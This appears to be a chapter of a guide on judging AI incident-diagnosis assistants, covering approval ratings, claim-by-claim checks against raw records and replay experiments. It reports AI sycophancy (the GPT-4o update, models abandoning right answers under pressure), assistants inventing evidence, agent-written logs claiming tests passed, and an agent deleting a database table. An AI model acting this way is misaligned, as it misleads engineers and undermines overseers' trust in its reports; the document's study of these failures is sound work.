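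Training on approval went wrong more clearly in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that its answers catered to users even when that made them less sound. For example, it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions.

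Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI also said a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong, which fits the earlier calculation in which complaints were more informative than praise.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users preferred it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up during an outage is also short-term feedback, because the engineer gives it before anyone knows the cause. An assistant trained on it would learn to produce whatever pleases the engineer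 at that moment, which could easily be a single confident answer that matches her own guess.

### Diagnoses that change under pressure

An engineer can influence a diagnosis and then approve it. If she writes "surely it was the release" and the assistant agrees, her approval partly reflects her own opinion. The assistant may not mention her influence, since the models in Young's experiment often failed to acknowledge the hints that had changed their answers.

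*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) measured how models respond to pressure on questions about cause and effect. In the main test, models judged whether the causal argument in each of 304 short cases was valid. In one condition, the user argued for the flawed reasoning. In another, the user said something like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink", whether or not the model's first answer was right.

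Arguing for the flawed reasoning had almost no effect on most of the models, although the paper's summary suggests otherwise. Asking the models to rethink had a large effect on several of them.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 35.1% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.3% | 0% | 61.8% | 87.2% |
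| GPT-4-Turbo | 62.1% | 66.7% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.8% | 0% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2% | 94.6% | 81.6% | 20.7% |

Engineers often ask "are you sure?" and take a firm answer as reassurance. Chang's figures show that the value of a firm answer as evidence depends on the model. Its likelihood ratio is the rate at which the model stands firm when it is right, divided by the rate when it is wrong. For GPT-5.2, this was 87.3/35.1, or about 2.5. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 24.2/94.6, or about 0.26, so a firm answer was evidence that the model was wrong.

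These ratios are rough because the models were initially wrong in few cases, about 37 for GPT-5.2 and about ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models are also older than the best available now, so an engineer would need figures for her own assistant.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a simple way to pressure a model without giving it new evidence. A student asks a model about laboratory results, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong with the results, without saying what. An engineer can likewise tell the AI assistant that a colleague doubts its diagnosis, without giving a reason. If the assistant then changes its diagnosis from the release to the backup, the records are still the same, so she has no more reason to believe the second answer than the first.

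### What an expert adds

The likelihood ratio of an approval also depends on who gives it. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, gives the example of a kind of outage he has seen many times. Claude's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. When they lose this store, they have to reprocess many conversations at once, and the number of requests on his graph roughly doubles just as errors appear.

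When Palcuie shows Claude the graph, it says that demand has increased and he needs more servers. The two lines do rise together, but losing the store caused the extra requests. He has corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's standing instructions helps with this outage, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others.

Palcuie says that new members of his team are immediately swayed by the capacity explanation. If a newcomer would accept it whether it was right or wrong, the newcomer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. Palcuie's own approval would be much stronger evidence, because he knows another explanation for the same graph and can look for signs of it. Extra servers might well have eased the outage, since the reprocessing is real work. The team could then have closed the ticket with the wrong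 cause on it.

Experts can also approve answers that stop too early. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed about 200 accounts all sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug. If Claude had also stopped at the bug, he would presumably have approved its answer.

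Based on both experiences, he asks colleagues not to share Claude's draft incident reports until a person has reviewed them, because the drafts are readable and convincing but jump to a single root cause. His team has Claude insert a "todo" wherever it is uncertain, and nobody treats the report as official until people have resolved every one. Otherwise, a wrong cause can end up in the collection of past incidents that Claude reads next time.

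### Time saved

Companies often judge an assistant by how much time it saves, but people are bad at estimating this. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), the incident researcher John Allspaw cites a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. Those tools are now old, but the result is a good reason to measure the time saved instead of asking users to estimate it.

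Measuring how long outages last still doesn't show whether the diagnoses were right. An assistant that recommended a rollback after every failure would shorten outages caused by releases, even if it never identified what was wrong with any release. Outages may also get shorter because the company has improved its alerts. To separate the assistant's effect from such changes, a company could make the assistant available for a random half of incidents and compare how long the outages last. This would show whether the assistant helps to restore service, which may be all the company needs to know before paying for it.

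Satisfaction is also the right measure of whether an explanation was clear and helped people decide what to do, since only the people who used it can say. Beth Adele Long, who answered questions alongside Allspaw, suggests trying a tool and asking the engineers, because they will quickly say whether it is helpful or annoying. She also points out that checking an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. A low rating for clarity points to a real fault in an assistant, since engineers are less likely to check a diagnosis they can't follow.

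### Collecting ratings that mean more

An expert who investigates before seeing the assistant's answer provides independent evidence. Suppose the shop's database specialist works from records that the engineer hasn't yet used, and is right about such incidents 70% of the time. If he names "release alone", the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.15, or 4.7, by the same calculation as for a second model with separate records. This raises the probability from 30% to 67%. If he had instead read the assistant's answer first and approved it at the 80% and 70% rates, the probability would have risen to only 33%.

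Blind ratings preserve some of this advantage. The specialist should write down his own diagnosis before reading the assistant's, and the form shouldn't show whether a diagnosis came from the assistant, another model or a colleague. If the company mixes in some past diagnoses it knows to be right or wrong, it can also measure how often its engineers approve each kind. It needs both rates to calculate an approval's value as evidence.

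Engineers should rate a diagnosis's clarity at once, but its correctness only after someone has established the cause. By then they may have forgotten details. Some of the engineers in Ahmed and colleagues' study couldn't clearly remember incidents from two months earlier, so engineers should note what they saw and did during the incident and later grade the diagnosis against those notes. They should do this for every incident, or for a random sample, because the people who volunteer a rating may be the most pleased or the most annoyed.

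Each rating should include a reason. "Correct, because the errors stopped after the rollback" supports only the claim that the release was necessary. "Correct, because requests were already holding their connections for 0.1 seconds before the backup started" would support "release alone", and someone else could check it. The form could have separate questions on whether the answer was clear, whether it helped, whether the release was necessary and whether the backup was. At the shop, the engineer can answer yes to the first two and probably to the third, but she should write "not checked" for the backup question.

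## Checking the explanation against raw records

The engineer has written "not checked" beside the question about the backup. To answer it, she has to open the logs, metrics and request traces herself instead of reading what the assistant wrote about them. For an incident this small, the work might take half an hour.

### How to do the check

1. Split the diagnosis into claims that could be true or false separately. "The release cut the pool, so checkout ran out of connections" contains at least two. Include claims that the text only implies, such as that nothing besides the release was needed.
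2. For each claim, fetch the original record by its source and time span, for example checkout's request traces from 13:30 to 14:02. Don't rely on the line the assistant quotes, because models sometimes invent evidence, and a genuine line can come from the wrong time.
3. Check that the record exists, that it contains what the assistant claims, and that the supposed cause comes before its effect. Among the mistakes that Riddell and colleagues list is confusing a counter, which only goes up, with a gauge, which gives the current level. A counter of all errors since January rises even in a good hour.
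4. Ask what each rival explanation predicts for the same record. If they all predict the same thing, the record can't help to choose between them.
5. Search for records that should exist if the diagnosis is true. If checkout ran out of connections, some requests must have waited for one. Finding no sign of waiting would count against the diagnosis, provided that the system normally records it.
6. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. An undecided claim stays undecided even if everything around it turns out to be true.

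*GSAR* (2026), a method for detecting unsupported statements by diagnostic agents, stores claims in a similar form. Each claim has its text, a label for the type of evidence, and a list of references to raw tool outputs or earlier claims. The list can be empty, so claims that cite no evidence are easy to spot.

### The checkout records

The engineer wants to know how long requests held their connections before 14:02. The assistant answers "60 milliseconds" and quotes a request trace. She opens the original and finds that the quotation is accurate, but the request ran at 14:06, four minutes after the backup started, so it doesn't answer her question.

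She then fetches the request traces for the half hour before the backup and for the period from 14:03 to 14:25. On average, a request held its connection for 40 milliseconds before the backup and for 60 during it. Checkout received about 200 requests a second throughout. Multiplying the rate by each holding time gives the number of connections it needed:

before the backup: 200 × 0.040 = 8

during the backup: 200 × 0.060 = 12

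The release had left checkout with ten connections, which is enough for the first figure but not for the second. Ten connections that each spend 0.06 seconds on a request can serve 10/0.06, or about 167, requests a second. The other 33 of the 200 fail, or about one in six.

These inputs are easy to get wrong. The holding time must exclude time spent waiting for a connection, and the request rate must include failed requests. If the engineer counted only successful requests, she would get 167 × 0.06 = 10 and conclude that the pool was just big enough. She will also never find a record of the "twelve connections busy" that the assistant described, because a pool of ten can't have twelve in use. Twelve is the number checkout would have needed.

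Averages also hide moments when requests bunch together. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, accounts for bunching if requests arrive at random and their holding times vary randomly around the average. With an average of eight connections needed and ten available, about 41% of requests would find every connection busy, but the average wait would be about 8 milliseconds. If checkout's settings let a request wait ten seconds before it fails, ordinary bunching would hardly ever cause a failure.

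The engineer can use the ten-second limit to check another prediction. During the backup, 33 more requests arrive each second than checkout can serve. After *t* seconds, about 33*t* requests are waiting, so a new one waits 33*t*/167, or about 0.2*t*, seconds. A request that arrives 50 seconds into the backup would therefore reach the ten-second limit and time out a minute after the backup started. The backup started at 14:02 and the failures at 14:03, which is consistent with this prediction.

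The three explanations predict different things for these records:

| Record | Release alone | Backup alone | Both together | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections needed before the backup | More than 10 | No prediction | Fewer than 10 | 8 |
| Holding time during the backup | About the same as before | Near the ten-second limit for many requests | Above 50 milliseconds, far below the limit | 60 milliseconds |

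The 50 milliseconds in the "Both together" column is the holding time at which 200 requests a second use up ten connections. The holding time before 14:02 is therefore strong evidence for deciding between the two explanations, because it must be above 50 milliseconds under "release alone" and below 50 milliseconds under "both together".

The engineer can now mark the claims in the assistant's account, including the ones it left unstated.

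| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The 14:00 release cut the pool from 50 to 10 | Supported | Version history contains the change, and checkout's start-up log lists a pool of 10 |
| Checkout needed about twelve connections | Supported only after 14:02 | It needed eight before the backup |
| Requests failed while waiting for a connection | Supported | Checkout's error log has these timeouts from 14:03 |
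| The release was enough by itself | Contradicted | Eight connections fit in a pool of ten |
| The backup slowed the database | Undecided | Holding times rose when it started, but something else may have started then too |
| Checkout would have coped with a pool of 50 | Undecided | Twelve is well below 50, but this is only a calculation |

Suppose the engineer would find figures like these 80% of the time if the failure needed both changes and, because of mistakes in the records or in her reading of them, 10% of the time under either of the other explanations. Leaving aside the recovery after the rollback, the probability of "both together" rises from 35% to 81%, and that of "release alone" falls from 30% to about 9%, compared with the assistant's earlier estimate of 90%.

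The answer is still a prediction. It depends on two assumptions: that the backup caused the slowdown, and that a larger pool would not have slowed the database further. Testing it means running checkout with one condition changed.

### A system that checks claim by claim

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds much of this procedure into a diagnostic system. A coordinating model proposes two to four explanations for an incident and splits each into claims. Models that specialize in areas such as storage or networks then search the metrics. The system stores every piece of evidence with its source, the part of the source it came from and a description, so a person can find it again.

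For each claim, a specialist returns a verdict of "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient", with a confidence between 0 and 1. JustDiag multiplies the confidence by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for a medium one and 0.75 for a low one. An explanation's score is the total for "supports" minus the total for "contradicts". Repeated verdicts on the same claim add up, so the score isn't a probability, and Bi and colleagues don't intend it as one. One claim in their examples contributed 6.90 points, which takes at least five verdicts because each can add at most 1.5.

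An investigation can end in four states. It is resolved if the best explanation has strong support, specialists have assessed enough of its claims, no serious conflicts remain, and no evidence needed to distinguish it from its rivals is missing. It is provisionally resolved if one explanation is clearly ahead but minor doubt remains. It needs more evidence if useful checks are still available. It is stalled if the system can't justify closing the case and further checks seem unlikely to help. A stalled case still includes the leading explanation, its rivals, the conflicts and a suggested next check.

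The researchers tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre and compared it with the same system without these mechanisms.

| | Without claim checking | JustDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score (out of 100) | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Process score (out of 100) | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Completed cases | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Average time | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave both scores. For the outcome score, it compared the diagnosis with an account written by the data centre's engineers. Bi and colleagues call these accounts "silver" references because the true cause of many incidents was never fully established, and they told GPT-5.4 not to treat the accounts as infallible. An outcome score of 57.7 therefore doesn't mean that JustDiag was right 57.7% of the time.

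The gain in the outcome score is also uncertain. Scores varied by about 20 points from case to case, so a difference of 6.7 points over 66 cases is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The gain in the process score is clearer, at about 2.8 standard errors, but less surprising, because the judge awarded that score for things JustDiag was designed to record, like linking findings to evidence and keeping track of rival explanations.

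Ten of the incidents were used to test the parts separately. Removing the links from findings to evidence lowered the process score from 53.8 to 35.4, but the outcome score only from 53.6 to 49.1. Evidently, a system can write a diagnosis that looks almost as good without recording where any of it came from. Removing the verdicts on claims lowered the outcome score more, to 45.9. With only ten incidents, these differences are merely suggestive.

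In one incident, a flood of connections overloaded a machine and then its storage. The system without claim checking identified the disks as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag favoured the flood of connections, which matched the engineers' account, but ended as stalled because it still lacked one check to distinguish this explanation from the closest alternative.

JustDiag resolved the other case in two rounds. It scored disk saturation at 18.73 and the next explanation at 0.98, and found no conflicts. The engineers' account described a burst of incoming traffic that exhausted the machine, with the disk activity probably a consequence. The claims about the disk may well all have been true, but JustDiag's two rival explanations concerned the processor and memory swapping, not a burst of traffic. Checking claims can't favour an explanation that nobody has proposed, so it is worth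 asking what could have caused the leading candidate.

JustDiag marked 61 of the 66 incidents resolved and stalled on only three. Bi and colleagues present the stalled cases as appropriate caution. The case with the flood of connections is a good example, but three cases are too few to show that the system stops when it should.

### Right answers without the evidence

An assistant can also name the right cause without retrieving the records that establish it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. For each fault, they saved the responses to a large set of diagnostic queries, so that every agent could choose its own queries while investigating the same recorded incident.

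For each case, people with experience of running such systems listed the facts that an investigation has to establish, about three on average. Several different queries could usually establish each fact. They then wrote a formula for which combinations are enough. In one case, a service received no traffic because its selector, the rule that picks which programs to send requests to, didn't match the labels on those programs. The formula was

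*M*₁ and [*M*₄ or (*M*₂ and *M*₃)]

Here *M*₁ is the fact that the service had nowhere to send requests, *M*₂ is the selector, *M*₃ is the labels, and *M*₄ is a configuration file that contains both. An agent that retrieves *M*₁ and *M*₂ has seen the symptom but only one side of the mismatch. The evidence closure rate is the share of cases in which the agent's queries returned everything the formula requires. Only tool results count, so an agent gets no credit for a fact it states without retrieving it.

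GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault in 68% of cases on each of two applications, but its evidence was complete in only 39% and 40% of cases. Nearly half of its right answers on one application (33.1% of all cases) and over two-fifths on the other (29.4% of all cases) had incomplete evidence.

Three runs by the agents illustrate the gap:

| What the agent concluded, correctly | What it had seen | What it never retrieved |
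|---|---|---|
| The shipping service's selector didn't match | No programs to send requests to, and a selector for "shipping_service" | The programs' actual label, "shippingservice" |
| A login service used the wrong database port | Refused connections at port 34001 | The database's actual port, 3306 |
| The product catalogue's code contained an artificial delay | Slow responses rising from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds | The code, which contained a three-second pause |

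A stopped database could also have caused the refused connections, and a network problem could have caused the slow responses. The agents' conclusions happened to be right, but an engineer with only the same evidence would have had little reason to choose them over the alternatives.

Wang and colleagues also gave the agents the list of possible components and fault types, which an engineer doesn't get in a real outage. It is much easier to guess well from a list than in free text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may investigate more thoroughly.

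Wang and colleagues examined 100 right answers from GPT-5 and two other models whose evidence had been judged incomplete. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an error message that pointed to the fault without checking the setting or resource behind it. In another 22%, it had guessed while the evidence still fitted several causes. In only 5%, the agent had good evidence that the annotators had overlooked. An agent that correctly eliminates every alternative still doesn't get full credit, because the measure requires it to have seen the faulty part itself. This is stricter than good reasoning requires, but it suits an engineer who is about to change that part.

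Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, retrieved everything required and still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases. A faulty query can also return a real but misleading record. In one investigation, an agent tested a connection on the wrong port, was refused, and could then mistake the refusal for a symptom of the outage. An engineer checking a quoted record should therefore also look at the query that produced it.

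How an agent organises its search greatly affects how often it gathers complete evidence. On the larger application, a simple loop of reasoning and queries running GLM-5.1 did so in 38% of cases, while the coding tool Codex, running the same model, did so in 81%. Accuracy rose much less, from 55% to 67%, so comparing only their answers would miss most of the improvement.

### What the records can't settle

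Records are often incomplete, so an engineer needs to know whether data is missing before she treats a log without errors as evidence that a service was healthy. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reports 60 queries in which agents had to say whether a healthy service had failed during an incident next to it. With ordinary records, they wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time, sometimes because they invented errors and sometimes because they mistook lost log messages for a silent failure. The researchers deliberately dropped data in 30 further trials, and a checking program flagged a gap in 28 and a cut-off record in the other two.

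Many systems save only a sample of their request traces to keep costs down. If checkout kept 1%, the engineer would still have enough traces to estimate the average holding time. But if a fault had affected only 50 requests, there would be a 60% chance that the sample included none of them. If a system keeps slow requests more often than fast ones, the sample will overstate the average holding time.

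Clocks on different machines can disagree. If the database's clock runs two minutes slow, a backup logged at 14:02 actually started at 14:04, after the failures it is supposed to have caused. The engineer can check this by comparing the times that checkout's log and the database's log give for the same request. Infrequent measurements can also hide the order of events. If the shop records the length of the connection queue once a minute, the queue's whole climb from 14:02 to 14:03 falls between two readings.

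Even an accurate order of events is only a rough guide to the cause. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave a diagnostic system a fixed procedure that included favouring the earliest anomaly. When they deleted that rule, the system solved a net eight more cases. They treat the result as descriptive because the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it should make an engineer wary of arguing that an anomaly is the cause because it came first.

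Knowledge of which measurements distinguish one fault from another helped their system most. They extracted such rules from the system's past mistakes on one installation and tried them on a second installation of the same application. The share of cases with every requested answer right rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. Step 4 of the check depends on this knowledge, since somebody has to know that a slow database and a small pool produce different holding times.

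A checker who already has a diagnosis in mind can find support for it too easily. To study the system's failures, Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the right answer and asked it to reconstruct the evidence for it. They warn that such a model can build a chain of reasoning that the evidence alone would not single out. The same can happen to an engineer who searches the logs for signs that the release was the cause. The checker can get some protection by writing down what each rival explanation predicts before opening the record.

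A hidden common cause can make two events occur together. If the scheduler that started the backup at 14:02 also started a large stock report, the report might have slowed the database while the backup had no effect. The holding times would fit either explanation equally well. The engineer can look for other jobs that started at that time, but she won't find causes that left no record.

When an AI agent is under investigation, it may have written some of the records. A line reading "all tests passed" in a log the agent wrote is another claim by the agent. The test runner's output is a raw record, provided the agent couldn't edit it. Records used to check an agent's claims should be kept where the agent has no permission to write.

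Sometimes the surviving records fit more than one cause, and rereading them won't settle which is right. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a set of test cases on failures of AI agents, classes such a case as unanswerable. It also notes that records can be good enough to detect a failure but not to locate its origin. An assistant should answer "undecided" in these cases, because naming a cause would be guessing.

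Statistical methods have the same problem. Gopal and Krishnan tried four that infer causes from patterns in metrics, such as Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series help to predict another. The metrics had one reading a minute, so fast effects looked simultaneous with their causes. All four methods put the faulty component among their top three less often than a simple rule that picked the largest anomalies. Better data might improve the methods, but finer measurements would still show only a correlation between the backup and the longer holding times. To find out whether the backup caused them, somebody has to run the database without it.

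### Keeping the records

Another person should be able to repeat the check and reach the same verdicts, or find the mistake. For that, the engineer needs to save more than screenshots:

- the original log files, metrics, request traces and version history, in the form in which the system wrote them
- every query she ran, including those that returned nothing
- the start and end of each time range, with the time zone and any correction for clocks
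- the sampling rate and any known gaps
- the assistant's full answer, with the model's name and version and the records it read
- a checksum for each file

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the code. The engineer should store the checksums away from the files, since a person or agent who could replace both could hide the change. A matching checksum shows that the file is the same one she read, but not that the original record was complete or correct.

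She should save the records soon, because many companies delete detailed ones after days or weeks. She should also include a period before the failure. In the checkout example, the most useful figure was the 40-millisecond holding time from before the backup, which an export starting at 14:03 would have missed.

Saved incidents needn't take up much storage. In Cloud-OpsBench, they averaged 3.5 megabytes for the smaller application and 8.8 for the larger one. But they contain only the answers to a fixed set of queries, and Wang and colleagues note that they can't be used to answer questions about earlier history or later changes. A company with enough space should also keep the original files, so that someone can later investigate a cause that nobody thought of during the incident.

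## Re-running the failure with one thing changed

The engineer still doesn't know what slowed the database. It could have been the backup or something else that started at the same time, such as a stock report. She can find out by running the backup herself on a copy of the system, without the stock report. If the database still slows down, the slowdown doesn't depend on the report.

Re-running the failure with one thing changed is an intervention, a deliberate change to one condition with the others held fixed. It can separate explanations that fit the same records because the scheduler no longer controls when the backup runs. In the original failure, the scheduler started the backup at 14:02, so anything else it did then could have caused the slowdown. If the engineer tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to start the backup, no hidden event can cause both the backup and the slowdown.

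In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, *P*(failure | backup) is how often checkout fails when a backup happens to be running, and *P*(failure | do(backup)) is how often it fails when somebody makes a backup run. A diagnosis is a claim about the second probability, but records directly show only the first.

The rollback at 14:25 was also an intervention, but it isn't enough to answer this question. It undid every change in the release at once and restarted checkout, and nobody redeployed the release to see whether the failures returned.

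### How to set up a replay

The engineer starts with a reproducer, a script that makes the failure happen again on demand. For checkout, it would start copies of the service and its database, send 200 recorded requests a second, run the backup and report how many requests fail. It has to produce the same failure as the incident, with about one request in six timing out while waiting for a connection, starting roughly a minute after the backup. If the copy fails because its database password is wrong, a larger pool won't help, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the pool never mattered. The run also has to last well over a minute, because a thirty-second run would show no failures even with the small pool and the backup.

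Before running anything, she writes down what each explanation predicts and what will count as a failure, such as more than 1% of requests timing out over ten minutes. If she doesn't set a limit in advance, she can read a 2% result as support for whichever explanation she prefers.

Then she raises the pool size, the suspected cause, from 10 to 50, leaves the rest of the release unchanged, and checks in the start-up log that the new size took effect. If the failures stop, she sets the pool back to 10 to see whether they return. If they don't, they may have stopped for some other reason.

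Changing the pool size means restarting checkout, and a restart throws away the queue of waiting requests. Checkout would then run cleanly for about a minute even if the pool were still too small. The engineer therefore needs a control, a run where she restarts checkout the same way but leaves the pool at 10. If the failures also stop for good in that run, changing the pool size wasn't what stopped them.

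She should repeat each setting several times and alternate between them. Databases often speed up as their memory fills with recently used data, so if she ran all the small-pool replays first, she might credit the larger pool with an improvement that came from the fuller memory.

Finally, a colleague should run the replays using the saved traffic, software versions and script. She can label the settings A to D so he doesn't know which one she expects to fail. If he gets different results, they probably depend on something she didn't save.

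### Four replays of the checkout incident

The three explanations concern two conditions, the pool size and the backup, so there are four combinations to try.

| Pool | Backup | Release alone predicts | Backup alone predicts | Both together predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | On | Failure | Failure | Failure | One in six requests fails |
| 10 | Off | Failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |
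| 50 | On | No failure | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| 50 | Off | No failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |

All three explanations predict that checkout will fail in the first combination, a pool of 10 with the backup running, and survive in the last, a pool of 50 with no backup. These two runs therefore serve as controls. If checkout had survived in the first, the copy could not have reproduced the incident, and the clean runs would not have been evidence about the cause. If it had failed in the last, something else would have been wrong with the copy.

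To see how much evidence the other two runs provide by themselves, suppose a colleague hasn't read the records. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the release alone caused the failure, a 30% chance that the backup alone did, and a 20% chance that both together did. Suppose also that any replay has a 2% chance of giving the opposite of what the true explanation predicts.

With a pool of 10 and no backup, checkout works. The probability of that result is 0.02 under "release alone" and 0.98 under each of the others. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives

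release alone: 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010

backup alone: 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294

both together: 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196

These add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the new probabilities. The colleague then does the same for the run with a pool of 50 and the backup on.

| | Release alone | Backup alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replays | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After pool 10, backup off | 2% | 59% | 39% |
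| After pool 50, backup on | 5% | 3% | 92% |

The probability of "release alone" recovers slightly at the end because the last run fits it and nearly rules out "backup alone". The engineer had already reached 81% for "both together" from the records and ends above 99%.

These figures assume that misleading results in the two runs are independent. A copy with much faster disks might avoid the failure both times because of the disks. But then it would probably also have avoided the failure during the backup with a pool of 10, and it didn't.

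The assistant had stated 90% confidence that the release was the whole cause, but the release was only part of the cause. It was necessary for the failure, since checkout keeps working during the backup with a pool of 50, but it was harmless alone. The replays also settled the two claims that the engineer had marked undecided. The backup slowed the database with no stock report running, and checkout kept working with a pool of 50.

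The distinction affects what the shop should do next. If it only cancels the backup and leaves the pool at 10, any other job that pushes the holding time above 50 milliseconds could bring the failures back. With the pool at 50, the limit is 250 milliseconds.

### When there are many suspects

Each added condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions would take 1,024 replays. Engineers have two systematic methods that usually need far fewer.

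Version bisection searches a program's history for the change that introduced a failure. The engineer takes an old version that works and a newer one that fails, then tests the version halfway between them. If that version works, the change came later, and if it fails, the change came in that version or an earlier one. Each test halves the range, so searching about 1,000 versions takes ten tests. Git, the most widely used version-control program, can run this search automatically if given a test that reproduces the failure.

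Bisection requires a reliable reproducer and a failure that persists in later versions once it appears. It also varies only the code. If the engineer bisected checkout's history with the backup running, she would find the change that cut the pool. With the backup off, every version would work and she would find nothing. Neither search would identify the backup as a cause. So when an assistant reports that it bisected the history and found the change responsible, it has shown that the change was necessary under the test conditions, but not that the release alone caused the failure.

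Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, can find combinations of differences that together cause a failure. It starts with a list of differences between a case that works and a case that fails. It splits the list into groups, tries each group alone, then tries the list with each group left out. Whenever a smaller set still produces the failure, it discards the rest and repeats the process on that set. If no smaller set does, it splits the list into smaller groups.

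Suppose eight things differed between 13:55, when checkout worked, and 14:05, when it failed. The first seven are settings that the release changed, and the third of these is the pool size. The eighth is the backup.

| Differences present | Runs | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | 2 | Both work | Split more finely |
| Each pair: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 4 | All work | Leave pairs out instead |
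| 3–8 | 1 | Fails | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1 | Fails | Discard 5 and 6 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8, each alone | 4 | All work | Leave single items out instead |
| 4, 7, 8 | 1 | Works | Keep 3 |
| 3, 7, 8 | 1 | Fails | Discard 4 |
| 3, 8 | 1 | Fails | Discard 7 |

After 15 runs out of a possible 256, only the pool size and the backup remain, and earlier runs showed that neither causes the failure alone. A search that could only keep one half at a time would have stopped after the first two runs, because neither half causes the failure by itself.

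The method guarantees that every remaining item is needed for the failure, but other combinations could also cause it. If a different pair of settings could also break checkout, the engineer would find it only by fixing the first pair and searching again. Some combinations may be impossible to run, such as a new setting without the code that reads it, so the search has to work around them.

### Failures that come and go

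If a fault shows up in 20% of runs, one clean run after a change means very little. The probability of *n* clean runs without any fix is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the failure rate. With *p* = 0.2, 14 clean runs would occur by chance 4.4% of the time. To get below 5%, the engineer needs roughly 3/*p* runs, or 59 for a fault that shows up in 5% of runs and 299 for one that shows up in 1%.

The probability that the fix failed depends partly on how plausible the fix was before the runs, so it is not the same as the 4.4%. If a successful fix would make every run clean, 14 clean runs multiply the odds that the fix worked by about 23 (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.044).

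The calculation also depends on the failure rate. If the engineer estimated 20% from two failures in ten runs, the true rate could be as low as 6%, the lower end of a 95% interval, and 14 clean runs would then occur by chance more than 40% of the time. She should measure the rate on the same copy, in the same week, with enough runs for a reliable estimate.

Many changes make a fault rarer without removing it. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% requires about 200 runs of each version. Making the fault more common first is often quicker, for example by increasing the traffic or slowing the database, provided the failure still looks the same.

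Intermittent faults are especially bad for bisection, because a single clean run of a faulty version sends the search into the wrong half of the history. With 14 runs per version, a search that tests five faulty versions has about a 20% chance of passing at least one of them by mistake.

### Replaying an AI agent

An AI agent's failures are usually intermittent, because the model may choose differently each time and the websites and tools it uses can change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task, and repeated each task three times without changing anything. The same failure recurred in only 68% of the attempts. They also repeated 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

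An engineer who rewrites an agent's instructions and sees it succeed once may only have been lucky. Luan and colleagues found that 6.9% of the failed tasks succeeded within three attempts with no help. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answers repaired 4.3%, and adding a second agent as a critic repaired 3.7%. Both methods would have looked mildly useful if the researchers had not compared them with reruns without help.

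A better experiment starts from a saved state just before the suspected step. The replay program runs the agent again but supplies the recorded model replies and tool results up to that point, then lets it continue live. In the same study, this raised the recurrence rate of the original failure from 68% to 81%, and the gain was larger when the program could reuse more of the run. The live part still varied. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had originally accepted.

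The engineer then replays the saved state many times unchanged and many times with one input changed. Suppose an agent deletes a database table in 15 of 50 unchanged replays, and in 3 of 50 after she removes a misleading tool message. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, so the message probably made the deletion more likely, although it can't be the only cause. If she had run just three replays without the message and seen no deletions, she would have learned little, because three unchanged replays would also show no deletions 34% of the time.

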